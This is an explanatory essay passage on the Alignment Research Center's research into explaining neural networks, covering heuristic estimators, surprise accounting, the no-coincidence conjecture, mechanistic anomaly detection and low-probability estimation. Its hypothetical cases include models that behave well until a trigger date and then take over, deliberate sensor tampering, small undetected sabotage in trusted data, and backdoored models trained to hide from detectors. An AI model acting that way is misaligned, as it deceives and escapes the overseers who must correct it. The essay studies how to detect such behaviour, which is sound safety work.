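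Another prediction of this kind now has a proof. Let λ(n) be +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Winer uses this function in a post for the Alignment Research Center to illustrate estimation that presumes independence. If its values behave like independent coin flips, the sum of the first N of them should be roughly √N in size. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a version of this claim, that the sum eventually stays below N^(1/2+ε) for every positive ε. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, in about 17 million lines of computer-checked code (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

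Number theory is a favorable setting for trying the method, though, because nobody chose the primes to have particular patterns. Gradient descent selects a network's weights to produce outputs that score well, so we should expect relationships in a network that would be implausible among the primes. An estimator for networks would need a way to learn about these relationships.

### Rules for weighing arguments

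Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient algorithm G that takes an expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns G(Y | Π), a best guess at the value of Y. The estimator always returns a number, unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it has a complete proof. Logical inductors also assign probabilities to unproved statements, but they give weight to arguments like the one about twin primes only after such arguments have predicted well.

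A good estimator should satisfy some basic rules. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. Once it has a proof that Y is at least zero, it should never estimate Y as negative. Its estimates shouldn't depend on irrelevant arguments, or on the order or repetition of arguments. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, it should estimate XY by multiplying its estimates of X and Y. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all these rules.

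The researchers had trouble estimating output probabilities even for small logic circuits. In one example with three inputs, presuming independence at every gate gives a 30/64 chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 1/4, because the two signals entering the last gate are strongly correlated. An estimator can accept advice about which correlations to track, but the best one they had designed often produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

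ARC's researchers then looked for a further rule, in work done mostly in 2023. Their idea was that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could use the prediction to correct them. Suppose you want the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any of them, you would guess 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. If you work out that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, your estimate rises to 90.5. Before you work out the next digit, your best guess about what your estimate will be afterwards should also be 90.5. In general, if Π′ is part of Π, then

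G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The equation corresponds to a theorem in probability theory, the law of iterated expectations, but it has two drawbacks as a rule for designing an estimator. An algorithm could satisfy it by recognizing questions about its own future estimates and returning the required answer as a special case. The equation also gives a designer little help in choosing G's outputs on simple problems, because it always involves G's estimate of its own behavior.

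The researchers therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average over some distribution D of problems. They called an estimator *accurate* with respect to a quantity X if

E_{Y∼D}[(Y − G(Y | Π))·X] = 0.

If an estimate of Y is accurate with respect to X, its errors are uncorrelated with X, so adding a multiple of X can't improve it. For instance, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent and have mean zero. The estimate 3b is right on average, but its error, 2a, is correlated with a, so it isn't accurate with respect to a.

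The researchers rejected accuracy after trying it on two problems. One was to estimate the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. The answer is a sum with one term for every way of pairing up the variables, or about 655 million terms for 20 variables. Large parts of the sum can be easy to calculate, and each part is a natural argument about the total. The standard way to combine two such parts accurately is linear regression, but the researchers proved that calculating the regression weights is NP-hard. They conjectured that no other efficient method would work in general.

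The other problem concerned the permanent of a matrix, which for a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. For large matrices it is extremely hard to calculate. Presuming independence in three different ways gives three estimates, which in the 2×2 case are

- from the row sums, R = (a + b)(c + d)/2;
- from the column sums, K = (a + c)(b + d)/2;
- from the sum of all the entries, M = (a + b + c + d)²/8.

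If the matrix entries are independent standard normal variables, the linear combination that is accurate with respect to R, K and M is 0.8(R + K) − 0.4M. When a is 1 and the other entries are 0, this gives −0.05, but a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. A good estimator should be able to correct this mistake once someone points it out. RK/M avoids the mistake and has a sensible justification, but it isn't accurate over any natural distribution of matrices, so requiring accuracy would exclude a reasonable estimator.

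The Alignment Research Center (ARC) left open how to formalize unpredictable errors. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC turned in 2025 to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling.

### Surprise accounting

An estimator combines arguments, but researchers also need to know how much of a behavior the arguments explain. ARC measures this by surprise accounting, which uses the formula

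total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no details in it that could have turned out differently, and a good explanation has low total surprise.

The Alignment Research Center works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs, and an OR gate combines their outputs.

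| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 256·log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 256·log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and removes about 15 bits of surprise, so it hardly helps by itself. But this pattern and the pattern of ANDs and ORs together imply that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true, so no surprise remains.

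In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but it need not be. If the circuit were a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation would probably treat its outputs as random.

Under surprise accounting, a list of everything a network has memorized counts as an explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise. If the network learned a general rule, stating the rule should take fewer bits than the list. The totals depend on how researchers encode an explanation. For example, counting a single bit for the last gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. ARC hopes to find explanations of trained networks by using gradient descent to minimize total surprise while the networks are training.

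### The no-coincidence conjecture

The search for low-surprise explanations can succeed only if they exist. A trained network has far lower loss than one with random weights, and there may be no explanation for this beyond training having found numbers that happen to work. ARC is confident that there is more to say because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, we would expect there to be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

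The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, posted in February 2025, turns this into a statement that could be true or false. ARC had discarded several earlier versions. One, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true for a fairly uninteresting reason. Another was about circuits that always output 1, and an algorithm could succeed at it without any explanation by trying a few random inputs.

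The final version is about reversible circuits, in which the inputs of every gate can be worked out from its outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π and accepts or rejects them, such that

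- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is roughly e^(−1024), or 10^−445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and this could be written as a short π.

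Less extreme coincidences don't need a reason. Hilton notes that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck.

If 99% were changed to 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked property, there is a short proof that none does. Most complexity theorists believe this is false, and so does ARC. The 99% version is much easier to satisfy, because V only has to detect structure that might give C property P and that random circuits rarely have. It doesn't have to establish that C has the property. For instance, a circuit that passes its first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the rest has property P with probability about 1/e. V may have to accept all such circuits, including those without the property.

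There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that ARC generated small reversible circuits with property P and that each had very obvious structure that gave it the property, but the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow. Many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. Some critics argue that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking every case. ARC replies that a reason can be much weaker than a proof, and that the conjecture covers only facts too unlikely to have come about by chance.

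Nobody has published a proof or refutation of the conjecture, and there may never be one. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Critics can't refute it by producing a family of circuits as a counterexample, because they would have to prove that every circuit in the family had property P, and V could accept that proof as advice. Neyman points out that they could still refute it indirectly, by showing that every V fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would not refute the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proved that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms, so the conjecture is a bolder claim than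 it first appears.

If the conjecture is false, a circuit can have an astronomically unlikely property that no short advice accounts for. A network's dangerous behavior might likewise have no short explanation, and an estimator given every argument anyone could find could still report a low risk. For researchers who aim at the worst case, this scenario would be a failure of the whole approach. The Alignment Research Center wrote that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and to change direction.

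A refutation would be less damaging if it depended on a flaw in the wording or on strange circuits that gradient descent would never produce. ARC could then limit the claim to trained networks, but it would need a new reason to believe it. The conjecture could also be true and still not be enough for ARC's purposes, since a short π might exist but be impossibly hard to find. Winer still relies on the general principle, but admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which someone identifies structure and uses it to correct an estimate. He writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

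## Detecting anomalous mechanisms instead of defining deception

If ARC found the kind of explanations it wants, a developer could use them to catch deception without having to define it or specify the model's goals. The developer would explain why a model does well on data where nothing is wrong, then flag any new input on which that explanation fails to account for the model's output. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The overseer only has to notice when a result that looks good was produced for a new reason.

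Christiano described the method in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. By then it had become ARC's main approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Mark Xu, who developed it with Christiano, compared it to quality control in a 2023 interview with Filan. A factory can measure its widgets and reject any that are several standard deviations from the average, without defining a bad widget. The overseer similarly compares the model's ways of reasoning, so an ordinary-looking input counts as anomalous if the model handles it in a new way, and a strange-looking input may be fine.

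Let f(x) be a number that summarizes the model's output on input x, such as 1 if the predicted video shows the diamond in the vault and 0 if it doesn't. On the trusted data, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the overseer asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] is due to the same reasons that make f vary on the trusted data.

### From trusted data to a flag

ARC's proposal comes down to these steps:

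1. Choose a trusted set of situations, and check them carefully enough that bad reasons, such as tampering, account for less than a small fraction ε of the good-looking outputs.
2. Find an explanation of why the model gives good-looking outputs on this set.
3. For a new input with a good-looking output, search for a part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted set but doesn't account for the new output.
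4. If there is such a part, treat the output as suspect. Reject the plan, or investigate it and then either retrain the model or add the case to the trusted set.

In the simplest case, the explanation is a list of separate reasons. Suppose the diamond appears on camera for these reasons, and the overseer sets ε at 0.1%:

| Reason | Share of trusted cases | Can the overseer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
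| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% | No |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.95% | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% | Yes |

The first two reasons together account for 99.95% of the trusted cases, which is enough. If a new plan would make the diamond appear by tampering, these two reasons don't account for it, and the overseer flags the plan. If the lock would stop a thief, every sufficient set of reasons includes the lock, and the plan passes. The overseer doesn't need to know which of the three reasons is the bad one.

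The overseer would also flag harmless reasons that are rare, such as a guard dog that stopped the thief in another 0.05% of trusted cases. ARC considered this error manageable, since a developer can reduce it by using cleaner trusted data and a smaller ε.

Real explanations won't divide so neatly, and the method depends heavily on what counts as a part. If the overseer could leave out any individual case, they could always find a sufficient part that doesn't cover the new input, and would flag every input. ARC therefore needs parts that behave more like the terms in a sum.

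In the vault, a predictor that simulates physics might forecast a steady picture of the diamond because light reflects off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief hacks the camera, that light no longer determines the picture. If the thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, which doesn't explain why the arrangement would survive a theft.

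The third step assumes that an efficient algorithm can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output. In the comments on the post, Christiano illustrated this with a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A few composite numbers, such as 561, also pass for every x. So a number can pass either because it is prime or by a kind of coincidence, and mathematicians have fast ways to tell which. Christiano knew of no clear case of two different mechanisms that no efficient algorithm could distinguish. He was looking for one, and had no general argument ruling one out.

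Another commenter worried that the overseer would need a second AI to judge the first, and perhaps a third to judge the second. Christiano answered that finding an explanation and finding a suitable part of it are both searches whose results a computer could check. That would avoid the regress, but only if someone defined explanations precisely enough to check them.

### A model that waits for its opportunity

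Filan raised a harder case with Xu, in which a model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Its developers train it only up to day 40, so they never see it misbehave. On day 50 it follows the same plan as before, so it isn't obvious that its mechanism has changed.

Xu replied that an explanation of the training behavior must account for the date check. Someone who read the model's algorithm would ask why it never attacked anyone during training, and the answer would be that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the explanation no longer covers what the model does. The overseer could flag any quantity that was constant in training and then changes, without knowing what the model will do next.

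A deceptive model might work out on each input what would best serve its goal, rather than contain something as easy to spot as a date check. If its good behavior in training is explained by the fact that it does what serves its goal, the same explanation accounts equally well for a later defection.

Christiano addressed a version of this objection from Vikrant Varma, who pointed out that deceptive reasoning would help cause the model's outputs during training and would therefore be part of their explanation. Suppose the model considers whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and always decides to tell the truth in training. The overseer can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the training behavior, because only the model's beliefs about the world vary from one training answer to the next. When the model later decides to lie, the simplified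 explanation doesn't account for the lie, so the overseer flags it. The full explanation, which includes the scheming, does account for the lie, but the overseer needs only one part of it that accounts for the training behavior and not the lie.

This reply is good if the decision really was constant, but it fails if the model was already misbehaving in small ways that nobody noticed. Suppose ε is one in a million and the model sabotages one trusted case in 10,000. An explanation that assumes constant honesty then covers only 99.99% of the trusted behavior, short of the required 99.9999%, so the overseer has to keep the part that produces sabotage. Later sabotage could then pass as normal. Raising ε above one in 10,000 would let the overseer drop that part, but it would also make more harmless reasons look suspicious.

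Christiano's reply also assumes that the decision whether to be honest is a separate part of the explanation. A model might instead rank every possible answer by how much it would help its goal, without ever deciding whether to be honest. The truthful answer might always rank first in training because developers reward it. An overseer could perhaps use that regularity in place of the ranking, but would then need another way to explain how the model arrives at the truthful answer. Christiano's reply still works if the model's beliefs provide that explanation, but the explanation may have no honest part to keep if the model arrives at its answers only by working out what its overseers will accept.

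One former ARC researcher doubts that a suitable boundary has to exist. A schemer that turns on its developers is arguably acting for its usual reason, to gain power over the long term. Defining that reason narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal would probably also exclude many innocent responses to new situations. Nobody has an algorithm that draws the boundary, so it is hard to argue about where it would fall.

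Xu also acknowledged that establishing that the trusted data is clean is complicated. He suggested starting with a randomly initialized model, which is too incoherent to hack any sensors, and checking at each stage of training that the new model gets its good results for the same reasons as the previous one. Developers then wouldn't have to certify a sophisticated model all at once, but each check requires the ability to compare reasons, which is what the method is meant to provide.

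Catching a defection is only useful if the developers can respond. They might shut the system down, examine the case, and retrain the model on it. ARC noted that this isn't always enough, because even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous if the system was running something vital, and people might be unable to judge the flagged behavior.

### False alarms on harmless novelty

Xu divides the problem by whether the new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. If they do, the overseer can flag every mechanism that didn't occur in the trusted set. With a million trusted samples, false alarms should occur very roughly once in a million inputs, and people can investigate each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to the trusted set. This might catch a model that defects once in a trillion inputs.

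A useful AI will also face situations unlike any in the trusted data. If no thief came near the vault during training, the overseer may flag a clever defense against a thief as readily as a hacked camera. Xu gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. We would want an AI to do something it had never done before to deflect the asteroid, but not to use the emergency to rebel.

ARC's answer is that the diamond must appear on camera "for the normal reason", in Xu's phrase, but may be in the vault for any reason. One commenter on Christiano's post raised the case of a new cancer drug, which can't cure anyone for the normal reason because no previous drug has worked. On ARC's approach, the patient can recover for a new reason, as long as they look healthy for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy.

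To separate the two, ARC proposed using more than one sensor. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each report the diamond in half of the trusted cases. If their reports were independent, both would report it in a quarter of the cases. Instead, both report it in half, because a real diamond sets off both sensors. Any good explanation of the trusted data must include this common cause, but it can ignore the possibility that both sensors are wrong at once, since that almost never happened.

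Xu gave an example with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops a thief. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the pressure plate. An AI looking for the cheapest way to get two good readings will spend $2 to fake them rather than $3 to build the wall.

The overseer now looks for a part of the explanation that accounts for each reading separately but not for both together. No such part exists for the wall, because the wall accounts for each reading by keeping the diamond in place, and explaining the trusted data requires the link from a real diamond to both readings at once. There is such a part for the fake readings, because the overseer can include each fault and still assume that the two never coincide. The overseer therefore rejects the fake readings and accepts the wall, although nobody built a wall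 in the trusted data.

Filan objected that a single cause might explain both fake readings, since the AI wanted people to see a diamond. Xu answered that the explanation must describe what the AI does to each sensor, but he found this area confusing. The same difficulty arises if the AI hires an accomplice to fake both readings, because the accomplice could count as one cause or two depending on how finely the explanation divides events. As of 2022, ARC had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

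A related proposal relies on the tendency of half-finished tampering to make sensors disagree. If some steps are removed from a plan to hack every camera, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. An honest plan with missing steps may let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras will all show that it's gone. An overseer could therefore test a plan by predicting whether the sensors would disagree if only some of its steps were carried out.

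A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion incomplete versions, though a clever search might not need to try them all. A more serious problem arises when the thief is hacking the cameras and the AI is defending them. Removing half the AI's defenses would leave half the cameras hacked, and the disagreement between cameras would make an honest plan look suspicious.

### Safe distillation

ARC's researchers also study an easier problem, safe distillation, in which everyone agrees on what counts as an anomaly. A developer has a model T that is trustworthy but very slow, and trains a faster model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which U and T would give different answers. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time U takes, so it can't run T to check. This seems possible in principle, because U must already contain whatever it needs to predict T's answers.

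Safe distillation may still be very hard, as an example from chess shows. T could be a program that finds the best move by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, and U could be a neural network that picks a strong move without searching. They would often agree, but no part of the network has to correspond to any part of the search, so it's unclear what an explanation of their agreement would look like. If T could also search the web, the explanation would have to include facts about what's on the web. Safe distillation doesn't require a definition of deception, yet it remains largely unsolved, which suggests that the lack of a definition isn't the main obstacle.

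### Experiments with quirks, tampering and backdoors

The published experiments described here test a weaker version of the idea. Instead of explanations in ARC's sense, they all use signs that are easier to compute to detect when a model is handling an input differently. Most of them measure success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

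Two studies from 2023 set up the tests. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers fitted a detector to internal readings from Alice's easy questions, and it scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

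The other study, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), introduced four sets of examples in which several measurements could all be wrong together. One set was a version of the vault in computer code. A thief's code might remove the diamond and rewrite a basic Python function so that it always prints "Diamond". The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted programs. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement falsely reported a diamond. The researchers' detection methods beat simple alternatives on most of the sets but fell well short of solving the problem.

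The score of 0.95 turned out to be flattering, because every normal question contained the name "Alice" and a detector could succeed by looking for it. At the research group EleutherAI, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 of each kind. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with different names. On most tasks this made the anomalies harder to detect. Average scores across detectors varied widely by task and model:

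| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors failed most clearly on the sentiment task, where Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name but the average detector did little better than guessing. The population result is harder to interpret, because the mix of true and false answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on every task and model, and concluded that such methods might be useful where the stakes are low.

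A more recent method did much better on a different test. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) made many small random changes to a model's weights and recorded how each change affected its performance on trusted examples and on a new input. If performance on the trusted examples and the new input rises and falls together, they probably depend on the same mechanism. If it doesn't, the new input is suspect.

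They tested language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In the hardest natural case, a model insulted users whose biographies showed they were software engineers. The new method scored 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four detectors that read the model's activations. When the researchers trained a model to disguise its activations from one such detector, the new method scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91. The new method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in arithmetic, but that test used only the original two names and did not shift from easy to hard questions.

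The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on a small model and 26 on a larger one, while the detectors that read activations took about a tenth of a second on the small model. It also needs fairly clean trusted data. In a test on images, when 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the anomalies, one version's score fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Nobody trained the disguised model to evade the new method, so its success doesn't show that the method would work against a model that was trained to evade it.

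Keenan and colleagues' explanation of their results also limits what the results tell us about deceptive alignment. They argue that a backdoor must avoid damaging normal performance, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that don't affect normal answers. That is plausible for a trigger that someone added to a working model. But a schemer that used the same planning ability to help people and to betray them would depend on the same weights in both cases, and the method could miss it.

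A detector can also score well and still raise many false alarms. If one input in a million is anomalous and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real anomaly. People would have to investigate them all or accept a system that often stopped instead of acting.

### Trusted data and the fineness of explanations

In late 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research effort on using explanations to detect anomalies, but the next year Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". By 2026, ARC had mostly put the work on hold. Winer wrote for ARC that nobody had turned the hope of detecting anomalies this way into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He couldn't begin to explain how the method would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although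 many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan but thought that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking.

Without a precise conjecture, it's hard to say what would count against the method. Ramana Kumar, commenting on Christiano's post, called the method unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, but the method seems to treat "the predictor knows" as meaning that the usual explanation doesn't apply. Christiano replied that critics could leave out the word "know" and look for a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the sensors, and no explanation distinguishes this from normal behavior. That is a fair challenge in the builder-breaker style, but nobody can settle it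 until "explanation" is defined.

The detector would use no concept of deception, but to choose the trusted data, people have to recognize bad behavior, including sabotage subtle enough to pass for an honest mistake. They can do this without defining deception, because they can use only cases they understand well. But a deceptively aligned model would pass even a flawless check of those cases, so detecting it depends on whether the explanation of its behavior has a separate part for the decision to cooperate.

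Someone or some theory has to decide what the parts are. If they are too coarse, "it does what serves its goal" counts as a single part and the betrayal goes undetected, but if they are too fine, the overseer flags every new kind of drill that a thief brings to the vault. A formal theory of explanation might settle the right level of detail without reference to deception, and ARC would then have avoided the concept altogether. If researchers instead have to adjust the level until the detector catches schemers and ignores new drills, they are relying on their own idea of what a schemer is. ARC has no such theory yet, so for now most of the problem of defining deception is moved into choosing which data to trust and how finely to divide explanations.

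## Estimating the chance of rare catastrophes without sampling

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more direct use for explanations, estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. The general problem, called low probability estimation, is to take a model, a distribution of inputs and a rule for which outputs count as catastrophic, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic output when such outputs are too rare to appear in samples.

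Neyman set out the plan for the Alignment Research Center. Developers build a detector C that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. C might be a group of AI systems that carefully investigate whether the model has done anything suspicious. If M(x) is the model's output on input x, and D is the distribution that the inputs come from, then

E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))]

is the probability of a catastrophe, at least as C judges it. The developers then do two things at once. They adjust D to raise this number, which amounts to looking for kinds of situations in which the model is dangerous, and they adjust the model to lower it. They couldn't just run C on every output after deployment, because C may take much longer to run than the model.

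### Why samples fall short

Passing every test can't rule out a very low failure rate, and developers who never see a catastrophe have no examples to train against. Even a tiny rate matters because it can rise steeply when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives this potential rise as the main reason for studying such probabilities.

Like the model that waits for day 50, the one in Hilton's example behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it by testing, developers need an input that convinces it that 2032 has arrived. They could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model would probably spot inconsistencies and conclude that it was in a test. Christiano wrote in 2026 that AI systems are fully aware when developers are evaluating them.

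Some triggers might be impossible to find in practice. A hash function turns any input into a short scrambled code that is quick to calculate but very hard to work backward from. If a model failed catastrophically only on inputs whose code was a long string of zeros, testers might never find one.

With a good estimator, developers would only have to find a distribution that contains a trigger. They don't know who will be president in 2032, but they can randomize the name and other details that might give the test away. Nearly all of the resulting articles would look fake, but the model might treat one as real. An estimator that examined the model's internals might find that three neurons each detect one detail, and that a catastrophe follows if all three fire. It could then assign the catastrophe a probability above zero, even if nobody found an article that triggered it, and training could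 lower that probability.

### What knowledge of structure saves

Neyman puts numbers on a similar case. Suppose C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold for the model's output, each condition holds with probability one in a million, and the conditions are independent. Then

E[C(M(x))] = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Brute-force sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe, or about 32,000 years at a million samples a second. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples, or three seconds. If they also understood why each condition holds as often as it does, they might need even fewer samples.

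The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator therefore has to account for any connection between the conditions, and ARC wants to supply it with advice, meaning extra information about the network's structure.

Other researchers make up for the shortage of samples by extrapolating. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a method in which testers blend the model with a version that fails often, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original model. The paper warns that the trend is only empirical and may break in other settings. Nothing guarantees that it would hold for a model with a hidden trigger.

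### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers believe that knowledge of structure should always be at least as useful as samples. They call this conjecture the matching sampling principle. Neyman begins with a version that doesn't quite work. Write M_θ for the model and the detector combined, where θ is the weights, and let the input x be a string of n random bits. (This can cover realistic inputs if M_θ also includes a generative model that turns random bits into text or pictures.) The claim is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, some advice π of length at most proportional to that of θ makes the following true for every ε > 0:

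- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε²·Var_x[M_θ(x)];
- G is mechanistic.

Here 1/ε² is a number of samples. Running the network on that many random inputs takes as long as the first condition allows, and the average of the outputs has an expected squared error equal to the bound in the second. If ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 1 on half of inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so G's root-mean-square error can be at most 0.005.

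To explain why this might be true, Neyman imagines a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the real average is 0.49. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. The difference is too big to be chance, so ARC expects the circuit to have some structure that accounts for it.

Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same input. In the small circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two halves as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both halves use x₂. G can be given this fact as advice. In another circuit, only the first ten bits might affect the output, with 49% of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings giving 1. There is no reason for that figure, so the advice would be only that the other 90 bits don't matter. G would then use its running time to check all 1,024 cases.

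If G has time for only 512 of those cases, it has to guess the rest and will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore hopes only to match sampling in general. Trained networks have much more structure, so ARC expects that an estimator that never did worse than sampling would do far better than sampling on them.

The safety plan needs that extra improvement because merely matching sampling is of little use when the event is rare. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ and G has time for a million runs. The variance is then about 10⁻¹⁸, so the bound allows a squared error of 10⁻²⁴, or an error of 10⁻¹². An estimate of zero easily meets this bound, so the principle could be true without giving developers a useful estimate of the risk.

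### Advice that contains the answer

The first version has a loophole. For any given θ, the expected output is a single number, so the advice can be that number and G can copy it. G would then give a perfect estimate without using any information about the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. G has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random, and the advice can't depend on which context comes up. The second condition becomes

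E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For example, c might be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, each with its own answer, and advice roughly the size of the network can't list them all. The advice therefore has to contain information about the network that helps with typical contexts. G doesn't have to be accurate for every c, because c might encode a complicated program. The advice is fixed before c is chosen, so it couldn't describe that program's structure.

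Neyman endorses this version of the principle. It is a bold claim because the weights θ could encode any computer program, which implies that one estimator could handle every program with a fixed limit on its running time, given suitable advice. This version is only a claim that the advice exists, but ARC also has a stronger version in which a second algorithm builds the advice during training.

### What "mechanistic" means

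Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and, on average, on error, so the principle is trivial unless G is required to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the network. Someone who samples instead assumes that whatever caused the outputs they saw also applies to the inputs they didn't try, without finding out what that cause was.

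Suppose the advice contains only a simple argument that the average output is 0. G runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

100/2ⁿ,

because it knows that a hundred inputs give a 1 and has no structural reason to think that any others do. For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the network really does always return 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, but G can't answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

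This rule helps with a model that behaves well until 2032, because a million clean tests would not count as evidence about untested inputs. But the rule can also make a mechanistic estimate dangerously low if the advice leaves something out. If 1 stood for a catastrophe in the example above, G would still estimate a near-zero risk after a hundred catastrophes in a row.

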